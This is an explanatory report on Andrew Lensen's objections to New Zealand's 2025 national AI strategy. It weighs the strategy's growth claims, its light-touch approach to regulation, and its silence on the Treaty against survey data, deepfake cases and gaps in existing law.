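# Andrew Lensen's critique of New Zealand's 2025 national AI strategy

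## The 2025 strategy and Andrew Lensen's objections to it

In July 2025 New Zealand published its first national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). In it, the government urged businesses to invest in AI and argued that existing laws could handle the risks without an AI-specific law. Andrew Lensen, a senior lecturer in artificial intelligence at Victoria University of Wellington, responded the same day, saying the government had put economic growth above protection from harm. He expanded on this criticism in an article that week, and in September 2025 he co-wrote an open letter asking for regulation.

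The government and Lensen both expect New Zealand to rely on large AI models built by foreign companies, and both want businesses to use them responsibly, but they disagree about what that requires. The government chose general law plus voluntary advice, while Lensen wants specific legislation and a body with enough funding to enforce it.

### What the government published

The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) wrote *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence: Investing with confidence* and released it on 8 July 2025. Shane Reti, the Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology, wrote in the foreword that New Zealand had until then been the only country in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, without a published AI strategy.

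MBIE took its definitions from the OECD. Artificial intelligence is a machine-based system's ability to infer from the inputs it receives and generate outputs. Generative AI is the kind that creates text, images, video or music from patterns in existing data, as ChatGPT does. The first definition is very broad and covers fraud detection and facial recognition as well as chatbots. This breadth matters to the dispute because several of Lensen's examples concern software that makes decisions about people, which need not be generative.

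The strategy says New Zealand should become a nation of "sophisticated adopters" that fit other people's AI models to local problems in farming, healthcare and education. MBIE concluded that the country should not try to compete in building foundation models, the large general-purpose kind that companies such as Google and OpenAI train, because building one often costs hundreds of millions of dollars and requires data on a global scale. The local successes MBIE listed include Halter, which combines AI with wearable technology for cattle, and Te Hiku Media, whose speech recognition transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy.

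Reti based his economic case on a 2024 Microsoft report, citing its figure that generative AI alone could add $76 billion to the economy by 2038, or more than 15% of GDP. The government thought businesses were moving too slowly to gain this benefit. MBIE cited one survey in which 67% of larger firms used some form of AI in 2024, and another in which 68% of small and medium-sized firms had no plans even to evaluate it. Only 38% of comparable Australian firms said they did not plan to adopt it. Newstalk ZB's *Govt goes for a 'light touch' approach in first AI strategy* (2025) reported that, the morning after the launch, Reti also said modelling suggested AI could free up an hour of working time a day.

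The government mostly offered to remove obstacles. MBIE named uncertainty about regulation; worries about complexity, ethics and risk; poor understanding of what AI is good for; and a shortage of skills. To address the skills shortage, it pointed to training subsidies already in the 2025 Budget. Firms would still make their own decisions about using AI. In MBIE's *Going for Growth*, the Cabinet paper behind the strategy, Reti told his colleagues that firms were "best placed" to make them.

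The government calls its approach to regulating AI "light-touch and principles-based". It applies New Zealand's existing general laws, including those on privacy, consumer protection and human rights, and amends them when a problem turns up. MBIE describes these laws as largely "technology-neutral", meaning they apply to conduct, whatever tool a person or company uses. For example, a firm can breach privacy law whether a clerk or an algorithm mishandles its customers' personal information. Cabinet had decided in June 2024, about a year before the strategy's launch, to prefer adapting existing legislation over writing a standalone AI Act.

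For its ethical framework the strategy relies on the OECD AI Principles, an international statement of aims that, by MBIE's count, 42 countries have agreed. There are five values in it:

- growth that benefits everyone, along with sustainability and well-being
- respect for human rights and democracy, which covers fairness and privacy
- openness about AI systems, and outputs that people can have explained to them
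- systems that are robust, secure and safe
- accountability for how those systems work

The Principles carry no penalties of their own. MBIE wrote that adopting them requires no "additional regulatory overlay beyond existing law". They are meant to guide how that law applies to AI.

The "Responsible AI Guidance for Businesses" came out the same day as the strategy. MBIE's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence strategy and business guidance now available* (2025), calls it a "practical, voluntary guide". It covers why a firm wants AI, whether the firm's ordinary management can handle it, and what to check at each stage of a particular system's life. The risks it addresses include those to privacy, human rights, cybersecurity, intellectual property and physical safety. Firms choose which parts matter to them, but MBIE's *About this guidance* makes clear that they must still obey the law.

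### Lensen's background and interests

According to his university staff profile, Lensen completed a PhD in computer science at Victoria University of Wellington in 2019 and has directed its artificial intelligence programme since October 2024. His main field is explainable AI, the study of methods that let people see why a system produced a given output. He has also collaborated on uses of AI in ecology, flood modelling and legal decision-making.

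He also has a commercial interest in the subject. Since January 2025 he has been a director of LensenMcGavin AI, a consultancy that specialises in the responsible uptake of AI, and he disclosed this when he commented on the strategy. In his article he also disclosed that MBIE, the ministry he was criticising, funds some of his research through competitive grants. Victoria University of Wellington lists one such grant to support facial recognition for kākā, a native parrot, which began in October 2024, and another for work on security flaws in software supply chains, which began in October 2025, after his criticism. It also lists a grant from NZTech, the technology industry's association, for survey work with the AI Forum, an industry body that MBIE cites approvingly in the strategy. These interests could bias him in different directions. Stricter rules might bring his consultancy more clients,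 but his MBIE funding gives him some reason to be lenient towards the ministry.

Lensen had wanted New Zealand to have an AI strategy, but he objected to the content of the one released in 2025. Shortly before the October 2023 election, in *Why ignoring the threat of AI puts everyone at risk* (2023), he criticised politicians for offering "barely a peep" on AI and warned of the consequences of having no "clear, homegrown AI strategy".

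### What he said in July 2025

Lensen first responded on launch day in the Science Media Centre's *NZ's first national AI strategy released*, a round-up of expert comments for journalists. He said the strategy was full of economic opportunity but "worryingly light" on ethics and the effects of AI on society, and ended by calling it "a dangerous path forward for New Zealand". RNZ, the public broadcaster, put both judgements near the top of its early-evening report, *Government unveils its first-ever national artificial intelligence strategy* (2025). RNZ's *Government launches new AI strategy* (2025) lists Emile Donovan's interview with him at 8:10 that night on the radio programme Nights.

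Lensen published a fuller version of his objections around 9 July in The Conversation, a website where academics write for a general audience. Other outlets soon republished the article, *NZ's new AI strategy is long on 'economic opportunity'…* (2025), including the New Zealand Institute of International Affairs, whose reprint is dated 11 July.

On 14 July, Lensen also asked MBIE, under New Zealand's freedom-of-information law, for every draft of the strategy and the feedback from consultation. A week later he asked how officials had used AI to write it, because he found the published disclosure too general. MBIE (2025) replied on 5 September with drafts from April and May and a summary of the feedback. It said that staff on the project had received licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant around May, and that MBIE had encouraged them to use it for tasks such as comparing documents, generating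 ideas and rewriting passages.

Lensen's concern is with harm that AI systems do now and with who oversees their use, rather than with advanced AI slipping out of human control, the danger that dominates much writing on AI safety. In November 2023, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, he said in the Science Media Centre's *AI Safety Summit in the UK* (2023) that technology executives liked to "scaremonger around AI taking over the world", whereas he was "much more concerned" about the next five years. He described bias, discrimination and misalignment as "immediate and pressing" problems. By misalignment he meant systems whose behaviour does not match society's views. His position has stayed between the extremes. On receiving an award for public commentary in 2026, he complained in Universities New Zealand's *Debating the future of AI and entrepreneurship wins academics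 Critic and Conscience* (2026) that public debate was stuck between talk of a bubble and talk of a dystopia.

Taken together, the comment and the article contain five objections:

1. The growth claims are unproven, and the government has put no new money behind them.
2. Principles and voluntary guidance will not prevent harm without legislation and enforcement.
3. The strategy is "essentially silent" on bias, deepfakes, lost jobs and interference in elections.
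4. It never mentions the Treaty of Waitangi, although AI systems from overseas carry particular risks for Māori.
5. It ignores the public's distrust of AI.

### The reasoning behind the objections

On growth, Lensen questioned whether much of the money in AI would reach New Zealand. His examples of that wealth were OpenAI, then valued at US$300 billion, and Nvidia, the chip maker whose market value had just passed $4 trillion. New Zealand cannot build rival models, because that takes tens of thousands of Nvidia's chips, but it can build products around existing models or fine-tune them by training them further on more specialised data. This is close to MBIE's own reasoning. But in his view the government "isn't offering any new money", and the barriers it promised to clear were few to begin with. Universities, which would have to supply the skills, were cutting courses and staff. He added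 that humanities research into AI ethics could not get government funding, because it does not contribute to economic growth.

Lensen's main objection is about law. A firm that ignores a principle faces no consequence unless a law provides one, so he told the Science Media Centre that principles were "not nearly sufficient" and asked for "clear legislation and well-resourced enforcement mechanisms". He thought the business guidance was useful on detecting bias, measuring a model's accuracy and keeping humans in charge of decisions, but objected that it was "entirely voluntary". He therefore ranked New Zealand among the most relaxed countries on AI regulation, with Japan and Singapore, and put the European Union at the other end. Reti had already addressed such worries in his launch statement. Inside Government's *Government launches NZ's first AI strategy* reports that he promised to manage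 risk through existing legislation on privacy, consumer protection and human rights. The central factual question is therefore how far those general laws apply when an AI system causes harm, and whether anyone has the means to enforce them.

Lensen found that the strategy did not address several harms of AI. Deepfakes, realistic fake images, video or audio of real people, had become a tool for bullying. He noted that even the ACT Party, which generally opposes more regulation, wanted to criminalise making or sharing sexually explicit deepfakes without the subject's consent. Image, video and music generators trained on creative workers' output were reducing demand for those workers. He also cited a New York Times report of at least 50 cases in which people may have used AI to mislead voters or discredit elections.

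Lensen spent longest on automated decisions. An AI system learns from past records, so if those records are skewed against some group, the system will tend to repeat the skew. A company might then refuse someone a job, a bank loan or entry to a supermarket because of something in that person's history. Modern deep learning models, which pass data through many layers of calculation, are so complex that it can be impossible to work out how they reached a decision. Explainable AI, which Lensen researches, aims to address this problem.

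The Treaty of Waitangi, or Te Tiriti o Waitangi, is the 1840 agreement between Māori and the British Crown that New Zealanders treat as their country's founding document. The strategy does not mention it, Lensen told the Science Media Centre, "not even once". His objection was practical as well as constitutional, because most AI systems used in New Zealand come from overseas developers, who designed and trained them for other populations. He gave the example of a healthcare AI system from the United States. Before a hospital relies on it, someone should test whether it works for New Zealand's patients, including Māori, and adjust it if it does not. He found no guidance on this in the strategy. Without oversight, he argued in the article, using imported systems in healthcare or justice could widen existing inequalities.

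Lensen cited one survey that ranked New Zealand third from last among 47 countries for trust in AI, and another in which 66% of New Zealanders were nervous about its effects. Reti also said at the launch that people would need to "develop trust and give social licence to AI use", and he presented the business guidance as a way to build that trust and acceptance. MBIE partly blamed firms' hesitation on media coverage that dwells on misuse and "dystopian scenarios". Lensen thought the nervousness was largely justified and was a reason to regulate. He favoured European-style rules that are stricter for uses of AI that could do more harm, and thought the nervous 66% might well accept slower adoption where a company was "doing something risky".

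## What the strategy and the Cabinet paper behind it say

Four of Lensen's five objections concern what the government wrote or left out, so its own documents can largely settle them. These are the strategy, the business guidance, the Cabinet paper that MBIE published in August 2025, and two drafts of the strategy that MBIE released to Lensen. They show what ministers and officials were willing to commit to in mid-2025, but not what followed, such as whether firms took up the guidance or whether people came to harm that a fuller strategy would have prevented.

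### Growth and new money

The strategy bases its case for growth on a $76 billion figure from Microsoft and Accenture's *New Zealand's Generative AI opportunity* (2024). Accenture, a consultancy, did the analysis with Microsoft, which sells AI software and cloud computing. Both firms stand to gain if businesses adopt AI.

Accenture sorted more than 19,000 work tasks across 400 occupations and judged that generative AI could automate 14% of them and help workers with another 24%. It then used published experiments to estimate the time saved. In one, ChatGPT cut the time people spent on a professional writing task by 40% on average. The estimated savings came to 275 hours per worker a year by 2038, which is the hour per working day that Reti mentioned after the launch.

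Next, Accenture simulated how workers would move between occupations as AI took over tasks, and used the change in the total wage bill to measure the gain in productivity. It applied that gain gradually to a forecast in which GDP reaches $495 billion in 2038 without generative AI. The $76 billion is the extra output in that one year. It is also the middle of three scenarios:

| Scenario | Time to full adoption | Use of AI | Workers | Extra GDP in 2038 |
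|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 5 years | Automation only | Skills do not adapt, and some people cannot find work | $39 billion |
| Central | 15 years | Automation and assistance | Everyone finds work, some of it in worse jobs | $76 billion |
| Upside | 10 years | Automation and assistance | Everyone finds work, with better jobs favoured | $102 billion |

The government's figure therefore assumes that nobody ends up unemployed because of AI, although lost work is one of the harms Lensen raised. Accenture's method does not deduct the cost of other harms either. The strategy is meant to speed up firms' adoption of AI, but in Accenture's scenarios the fastest adoption brings the smallest gain. Accenture changed several assumptions at once, so its model does not isolate the effect of speed. But Microsoft and Accenture warn that rapid adoption aimed only at cutting costs would keep the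 benefits near the bottom of the range.

Ministers and officials left out the range and these conditions. In its one-page summary of the strategy, MBIE wrote that AI could add $76 billion to GDP by 2038. In the Cabinet paper MBIE released, Reti gave the figure as "up to $75 billion", which turns the middle estimate into a maximum. Vanessa Sorenson, who runs Microsoft New Zealand, later made the opposite error in *Unlocking New Zealand’s $3.4 billion AI advantage*, where she gave the range as $76 billion to $108 billion, making the middle estimate the minimum. She also cited new research by Mandala, a Microsoft partner, which put the gains from AI applications and data centres at $3.4 billion by 2035. That measure is narrower but closer to Lensen's question of how much of the money in AI New Zealand could capture.

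Lensen was right that the growth claims are unproven, as any projection to 2038 must be. The stronger complaint is that the government quoted one number from a wide range and left out the assumptions behind it. One of those assumptions supports him. Microsoft warned in *Generative AI expected to more than double New Zealand's productivity* (2024) that the country could miss out on at least $33 billion without more attention to policy, skills and trust in AI.

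Lensen (2025) also wrote in *NZ's new AI strategy is long on 'economic opportunity'* that companies would get no new money, which was correct at the time. Reti had told Cabinet that publishing the strategy had "no immediate financial implications" and that related work would draw on existing budgets or separate funding decisions, according to the paper MBIE released. The sums MBIE listed in the strategy were mostly for other purposes or already in place. They included $213 million in general tuition and training subsidies, and $71 million for a research platform in superconductors, magnets and similar technology. A 15% tax credit for research and development, which firms can claim for AI projects, dates from 2019.

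Two months later, MLex's *New Zealand govt commits NZ$70 million to AI research funding* (2025) reported on 18 September that the government would spend NZ$70 million of new money over seven years through the New Zealand Institute for Advanced Technology. The money is for AI research and applications in areas including precision health and agriculture. Some of it may help companies turn research into products, which would partly meet Lensen's complaint. But the purposes MLex listed do not include helping ordinary firms adopt existing tools, or the enforcement he wanted the government to fund.

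### "We won't regulate"

Lensen wrote that the strategy's regulatory guidance "essentially says 'we won't regulate'". Taken literally, this is wrong. MBIE wrote that the government can update existing laws "as and when needed", both to enable innovation and to address new risks, and in the conclusion it called this a commitment. In its September 2025 letter to Lensen, MBIE cited as an example a code that the Privacy Commissioner had recently issued under the Privacy Act. The code has the force of law and applies to businesses and organisations that use biometric technology.

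On launch day he was more careful, telling the Science Media Centre that the government was "all but ruling out new legislation" for managing AI's risks. That is roughly accurate if he meant a dedicated AI law, since Cabinet preferred in 2024 to adapt existing law. In the Cabinet paper published by MBIE, Reti reported that the proposal had no legislative implications and needed no regulatory impact assessment because it changed no rules. The strategy names no law that the government intends to amend to protect people from AI, and gives no date or test for deciding that a law needs amending.

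Reti also asked Cabinet to agree that the strategy would promise rules "no more restrictive than comparator countries in the OECD". This promise sets a maximum level of regulation but no minimum. The maximum depends on which countries count as comparators, and Reti did not list them. Denmark and Ireland, both small, wealthy OECD members, apply the European Union's AI Act. If they count, New Zealand could adopt the rules that Lensen favours and still keep the promise. MBIE left the sentence containing this promise out of the published strategy.

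The government's reason for restraint was that businesses invest more when they trust the rules to stay stable. In *NZ's AI Strategy*, a seminar talk at Victoria University of Wellington, Ali Knott checked MBIE's sources. He could not find this claim in the US Congressional Research Service report that MBIE cited for it. MBIE had also cited a 2023 Brookings Institution report for the claim that countries with clear AI strategies do better than those without. Knott found that New Zealand was listed in that report among the countries that already had a strategy, and ranked high for AI readiness. He also asked which rules would burden New Zealand firms, since most regulation of generative AI will probably fall on the companies that supply it. The argument about stable rules may still be correct, but MBIE gave poor evidence for it.

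The Privacy Commissioner, the independent official who oversees the Privacy Act, took a position between Lensen's and the government's. At the request of the Commissioner's office, Reti included a comment from the Commissioner in the Cabinet paper, which MBIE later released. The Commissioner agreed with the government that New Zealand did "not need specific AI regulation at this stage", but also said that the strategy missed the chance to consider risks and concerns fully, and that the office had yet to see any analysis of where existing rules worked and where they left gaps. The Commissioner thought some gaps were already known and that updating the Privacy Act would be an achievable first step. These criticisms are awkward for the government, whose approach depends on existing law being adequate or easy to fix. The comment also counts against Lensen's position, because a regulator who shared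 his worry about risk did not think an AI law was needed at this stage.

### Silence on harms

Lensen called the strategy "essentially silent" on the harms he had listed. Deepfakes and election interference do not appear in it. MBIE mentioned job displacement only in its complaint about media coverage, and did not discuss whether jobs will be lost. It acknowledged that the public had asked the government to protect artists and cultural organisations from threats such as data scraping, the mass copying of online material, but promised only to monitor developments overseas.

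MBIE listed bias, privacy, security and human oversight of critical decisions under "Perceived complexity, ethics, and risk", one of its barriers to adoption. It treated them there as reasons firms hesitate to use AI, and did not consider the people affected, such as someone refused a loan by a biased system. It offered the business guidance as the remedy.

The guidance is more substantial than the strategy on these points. According to AJ Park's *New Zealand issues long-awaited guidance for businesses on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary by an intellectual property firm, it covers AI in general and not just the generative kind, so it applies to the automated decisions that worried Lensen most. Knott went through what it asks of firms:

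- pick tasks that suit AI, weigh the costs and benefits, and choose the right tool
- assess risks in advance and plan for what to do if something goes wrong
- protect confidential information, including in what staff type into a chatbot
- train staff, and set up a governance team with security, legal, privacy and communications people on it
- tell clients about the use of AI
- keep a person involved in big decisions, and watch for automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily

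A firm that did all this would avoid many of the harms Lensen lists. But the guidance calls it "good practice" to tell people they are dealing with generative AI, which Knott thought was "pretty weak".

The drafts had more on risk. MBIE shared the first in April 2025 and the MBIE draft that followed in May kept most of the same passages, but many of them had gone by July:

| Subject | Drafts of April and May 2025 | Strategy of July 2025 |
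|---|---|---|
| Approach to AI policy | "Proportionate and risk-based", with guardrails where needed | "Light-touch and principles-based" |
| Security | Sections on misuse by states, criminals and terrorists, and on cyberattacks | No such sections |
| Jobs | AI will displace some tasks, and officials are monitoring the labour market with unions and employers | No such passage |
| Medical AI | The government is exploring "risk-based, proportionate regulation" | No mention of this |
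| Measures of success | Four in the May draft, none of them about harm | None |
| Review | The May draft promised to refresh the government's actions in 2026 | No date |

The medical entry is notable because Lensen went on to ask for risk-based regulation, which officials had been considering for that one sector. MBIE did not explain the cuts in its letter to him. A change of scope may partly explain them, since the drafts had chapters on healthcare and public services and the final version concentrates on private business, but it does not explain why the passage on jobs disappeared. The new label for the government's approach may matter less. *New Zealand releases ‘Responsible AI Guidance for Businesses’*, by the law firm Duncan Cotterill, still described the published documents as in line with a "proportionate and risk-based approach".

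People MBIE consulted had asked for more attention to harm. One summary of their comments, which MBIE released, includes questions about safeguards and a recommendation for a coordinated effort to reduce harm. The summary is weak evidence of how widely these views were held, because an official had told Microsoft's Copilot to write it and to remove the names of agencies. MBIE told Lensen that staff had checked the results against the original comments. In the Cabinet paper MBIE published, Reti acknowledged that many outside groups wanted more direct intervention, by which he meant more policy work and investment in national capabilities, not necessarily regulation.

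"Essentially silent" is accurate for deepfakes and elections and nearly accurate for jobs, but it is an exaggeration for bias and creative work. The government mentioned both of those problems, but offered only voluntary advice on bias and a promise to watch the effects on creative work.

### The Treaty of Waitangi

Lensen is correct that the strategy does not mention the Treaty. The April and May drafts released by MBIE don't mention it either, so nobody removed it at a late stage. Officials did hear calls to address it. Another Copilot summary of the consultation, also from MBIE, records requests for more emphasis on ethics and privacy, particularly in relation to Treaty obligations and Māori data sovereignty (Māori control of data that comes from or describes them). It also lists a proposal for a Māori AI governance board.

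In the strategy, MBIE praised two Māori technology organisations, Te Hiku Media and KIWA Digital, and gave one of the two case studies to cultural intellectual property. In that case study, MBIE warned that developers might train AI models on Māori knowledge without consent. It said Te Puni Kōkiri, the ministry for Māori development, was "exploring ways" to prevent commercial misuse, and pointed to existing guidance on Māori data.

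Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori specialist in AI governance, thought this was enough. He told the Science Media Centre that the documents contained tens of references to Māori, their data and their customs, which together amounted to the principles of the Treaty and to "fair and representative consideration" of Māori. He added that other laws protect Māori rights whether or not a strategy repeats them, and gave the example of the Data and Statistics Act 2022, which has a Treaty clause. Taiuru disclosed that he chairs the AI Forum's Māori advisory panel. MBIE's letter shows that this panel had commented on the strategy in April.

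His argument shows that the strategy can leave out the Treaty's name without ignoring Māori, but it is weaker on protection. The Data and Statistics Act guides Stats NZ, a government agency, while the strategy is for private firms. Even within government, Taiuru's own research found patchy practice. *Developments, cultural appropriation/taxation with Māori in AI and Data Governance* (Taiuru, 2025) reported on information requests to 39 public bodies. Twenty-eight had no staff time assigned to Māori data, and eight of the 24 with a data strategy or policy did not recognise Māori and Treaty rights in it.

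Other Māori leaders base ethical AI on the Treaty. Rāhui Papa, who chairs the Māori data organisation Te Kāhui Raraunga, said in RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* that ethical AI "starts with honouring te Tiriti". The industry's own body, AI Forum, similarly says in *Empowering Organisations for Inclusive & Responsible AI Adoption in Aotearoa New Zealand*, a website meant to complement the business guidance, that responsible AI begins with good data governance and the Treaty's principles. Government agencies have continued to leave the subject to one another. The Ministry for Regulation (2026) said no specific Māori expertise had gone into its AI guidance for regulators, which refers readers elsewhere for detail on the Treaty and Māori data.

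Taiuru's reply does not resolve Lensen's practical complaint. The case study is about companies taking Māori knowledge to build AI, but Lensen was asking whether AI built overseas works properly for Māori. The strategy has no advice on testing that.

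## Surveys, reported harms and gaps in existing law

Lensen argues that New Zealanders' distrust of AI is a reason to regulate it, and that general law and voluntary advice will not prevent harm. The government's documents cannot settle either objection. Opinion surveys can partly test the first, and the second depends on what has gone wrong so far and what the law could do about it.

### How far New Zealanders distrust AI

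The ranking Lensen cited, third from last among 47 countries for trust, comes from a University of Melbourne study done with the consulting firm KPMG. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Australia Lags in Trust of AI Despite Growing Use*, the researchers surveyed a representative sample of 48,340 people between November 2024 and January 2025. That averages about 1,000 people per country, enough to measure national opinion to within roughly three percentage points, though a difference of one or two places in the ranking may mean little. The New Zealand summary, KPMG's *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), includes these results:

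| View or experience | Share of New Zealanders |
|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 34% |
| Accept or approve of AI | 48% |
| Expect AI to bring a range of benefits | 66% |
| Concerned about negative outcomes | 76% |
| Believe the risks outweigh the benefits | 44% |
| Believe AI regulation is required | 81% |
| Believe current safeguards are sufficient | 23% |
| Aware of AI regulations and policies in their country | 6% |

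In the Cabinet paper that MBIE released, the Privacy Commissioner noted that New Zealanders were the least likely of the 47 nationalities surveyed to have a high acceptance of AI, and that four in five did not see current regulation as adequate. Some of those people may have been unsure, and hardly anyone surveyed knew of any AI rules. The result is good evidence that people feel unprotected, but weak evidence about whether the law protects them.

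Lensen's other figure, the 66% who are nervous about AI, comes from the polling company Ipsos. Reti also cited Ipsos, telling Cabinet that its 2024 survey ranked New Zealand second out of 32 countries for concern about AI products and services. He listed low public trust among the country's challenges. Ministers therefore knew about the distrust but treated it mainly as an obstacle to adoption. Lensen was wrong if he meant that the government was unaware of it.

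Many of the people who worry about AI must also be using it. In *Could NZ's next Christchurch Call be a push for fairer, safer AI?*, Lensen, Plaut and colleagues (2026) cited a 2026 report by InternetNZ, which manages the .nz domain. It found that nearly eight in ten New Zealanders had used AI tools in the past year, and more than half used them at least weekly. They also cited a recent survey in which half of respondents were extremely or very concerned about what AI means for misinformation, privacy and misuse, and another in which two-thirds said they would give up a company's products if its use of AI worried them.

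The business surveys are harder to reconcile. The strategy says that 67% of larger firms use AI, a figure from the IT company Datacom, and that 68% of small and medium firms have no plans to evaluate it, a figure from the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research. By November 2025 the AI Forum put regular use at 82% to 87% of businesses, according to The Spinoff's *Politicians are happy to use AI. Are they willing to regulate it?* (2025). These surveys probably reached different kinds of firm. None of the figures shows that small firms avoid AI because of public distrust. They could equally be put off by cost or by having no obvious use for it.

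### Whether regulation would raise trust

In the Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation*, Lensen said that regulating quickly would give businesses "regulatory confidence" and increase public trust. Chris McGavin, who runs a consultancy with Lensen and co-wrote the open letter, said the lack of certainty had "likely stifled innovation more than promoted it". In the strategy, MBIE argued that firms invest when rules are stable and leave them room to experiment.

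A single round of polling cannot test either of these claims about cause and effect. New rules may not reassure people who never hear about them, and almost nobody had heard of the existing ones. Comparing countries does not help yet. Crowdfund Insider reported that acceptance was also among the lowest in the Netherlands, where the European Union's AI Act applies, but the researchers finished their survey just before the Act's first obligations took effect in February 2025. Repeating the survey after people have lived under the Act for a few years would be a fairer test.

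Lensen's argument about trust also seems to conflict with his July 2025 article, which suggested that there were few barriers to adoption for the government to remove. In November he told The Spinoff that companies were "sheepish" about AI's benefits because of low social trust and "no certainty in the regulatory space". Uncertainty about regulation is one of the barriers MBIE named. The two statements are consistent if he meant in July that few rules stop firms from using AI. In that case, he and MBIE largely agree about what deters firms but disagree about whether new legislation or a promise of restraint would reassure them.

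In 2026, Lensen and colleagues called the survey findings a "clear mandate" for safe, responsible AI. The findings show wide support for that aim and give the government a reason to act, but they do not establish which kind of law it should write. The 81% who want regulation include people who might be satisfied with a stronger Privacy Act as well as people who want a dedicated AI law.

### Harms in New Zealand and abroad

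The best evidence of harm within New Zealand concerns sexual deepfakes. In May 2026 a judge in Auckland's North Shore District Court sentenced a 21-year-old man to 24 months' intensive supervision. *First NZ sentencing for creating, sharing deepfake porn images* (Higgins, 2026) described the case as the country's first prosecution of its kind. In 2024 the man had taken photos from four young women's social media accounts, altered them to make explicit images and shared them widely, including with the women's friends and families. One of the women said he had altered hundreds of her pictures, some taken when she was 14 or 15. Strangers found the images under her name on a pornography site and began messaging her. She told the court she had panic attacks and had cut back her social life.

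Nobody knows how many similar cases there are. RNZ (2025) reported that police do not track deepfake offences because they have no offence code for them. The large numbers cited come from abroad. *NZ is criminalising sexualised deepfakes* (Mudgway, 2026) cites an estimate that people may have used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to generate three million sexualised images, and a study which found that 98% of deepfake videos online were pornographic.

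There is much less evidence of biased decisions in New Zealand. In 2024, during Foodstuffs North Island's trial of facial recognition in its supermarkets, staff at a Rotorua store mistook a Māori woman for a banned shopper. The company blamed human error. Lensen's other examples, a refused job or bank loan, are hypothetical, and actual cases come from overseas. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes AI profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee added that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them. This could explain why so few cases have surfaced in New Zealand, but it is not evidence that more exist.

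Fakes have been documented in New Zealand election campaigns, but no one has shown that they affected a result. Lensen and Geddis (2026), in *AI is already creeping into election campaigns. NZ's rules aren't ready*, reported that bogus news sites on Facebook had shared deepfake videos of politicians meeting at Waitangi and announcing policies. The National Party, which led the government, had used AI in attack ads in 2023 and later posted AI cartoons of opposition leaders. Shortly before the November 2026 vote, Donnell (2026), in *Unity at last*, described AI-generated scare ads from the broadcaster Reality Check Radio. Obvious cartoons pose a different problem from convincing fake announcements, which deceive people about what a politician said.

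### The gap for deepfakes

Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury who helped write the open letter, has given the most detailed account of where existing law falls short on deepfakes. The Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015 makes it a crime to post harmful material online, but prosecutors must prove that the person intended to cause serious emotional distress and that the victim suffered it. In 2022 Parliament made it an offence to share an "intimate visual recording" without consent, and prosecutors do not have to prove intent to harm for this offence.

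The difficulty is in the definition of a recording, which Parliament wrote for the Crimes Act 1961 in the early 2000s to deal with hidden cameras in places where people reasonably expect privacy, such as bathrooms and changing rooms. Mudgway told the Science Media Centre that a deepfake involves no such place because the scene is not real. Mudgway argued in 2026 that the law may therefore be clearer when an intimate image is real than when it is fabricated.

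The first prosecution supports her account. According to Higgins, police could bring it only because one victim's father, an IT expert, tracked the man down and obtained a confession that showed he meant to cause harm. Most victims have no relative who can do this, and without a confession a defendant can say the images were a joke.

A short bill from ACT Party MP Laura McClure, the *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill*, would extend "intimate visual recording" in both Acts to images that someone has "created, synthesised, or altered". Prosecutors could then use the 2022 offence against people who share deepfakes, without proving a motive. The bill passed its first reading in the New Zealand Parliament unanimously on 20 May 2026. In July, McClure told the select committee examining it that police tended not to pursue such cases, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Deepfake bill 'first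 step' in AI regulation* (2026). She called the bill a first step and encouraged MPs to consider wider changes, possibly including regulation of AI.

The deepfake bill appears to have lapsed when Parliament dissolved on 1 October for the election. The committee's report was not due until 19 November, according to the bill's progress page, New Zealand Parliament's *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2026). News Wire's *Parliament rises for the 2026 election with 60 bills unfinished* (2026) counted 25 bills still in select committee among those that would lapse. The next Parliament can vote to revive a lapsed bill, but the parties had not yet formed a government as of 23 November, according to Oliver's *NZ First remains silent about whether Michael Laws will be an MP* (2026).

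A small amendment to general law would close the gap that Mudgway identified, as the government's approach assumes. But the government had promised to update laws as needed, and it was a backbencher who proposed this change, in a bill drawn by ballot. The gap was still open nearly a year and a half after the strategy came out.

### How much existing law already covers

Tom Barraclough, director of the Brainbox Institute, a research organisation, set out the case for relying on existing law in a presentation in March 2024. He argued for regulating the people who design and use AI rather than the computer programs. Many laws already do this, and his examples included the Privacy Act, the Official Information Act, workplace safety law and the rights of healthcare consumers. He did not expect New Zealand to pass an AI Act, because the task was complex, enforcement against overseas companies would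 be difficult and some might leave the market. If Parliament did legislate, he expected a targeted law, for example on crimes using synthetic media, a prediction that McClure's bill closely fits.

Barraclough's list shows that laws apply to AI, but not that they work well. Lensen gave The Spinoff two examples of laws he thought needed updating. The Bill of Rights Act prohibits ethnic discrimination, but developers may have trained an AI model on biased data. The Official Information Act lets people find out about decisions made about them, such as a ruling on an accident compensation claim, but an agency may be unable to explain what its AI system did.

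The first example is weaker than it looks because the Human Rights Act 1993 covers ordinary banks and employers, even though the Bill of Rights Act binds only the government and others performing public functions. The Human Rights Act also prohibits indirect discrimination, where a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason. A biased lending model could already break that law even if nobody intended the bias. The harder problem is proving it, because a rejected applicant sees only her own result and cannot compare it with everyone else's.

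The second example shows a problem in practice more clearly than a gap in the law. An agency's duty to give reasons still applies when it uses software, so an agency that cannot explain a decision has arguably already broken the Act. However, the Act does not stop agencies from buying systems whose decisions cannot be explained, and it does not apply to private firms, which are the strategy's main subject.

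Election law has gaps that have little to do with AI. Lensen and Geddis explained that New Zealand has no general ban on false election advertising. Publishing a statement you know to be false in order to influence votes is an offence only in the last three days of voting, which now runs for 12 days. They proposed extending the ban to the whole voting period, a technology-neutral change of the kind the government prefers. Their other main proposal, a duty to disclose the use of AI in election ads, would be specific to the technology.

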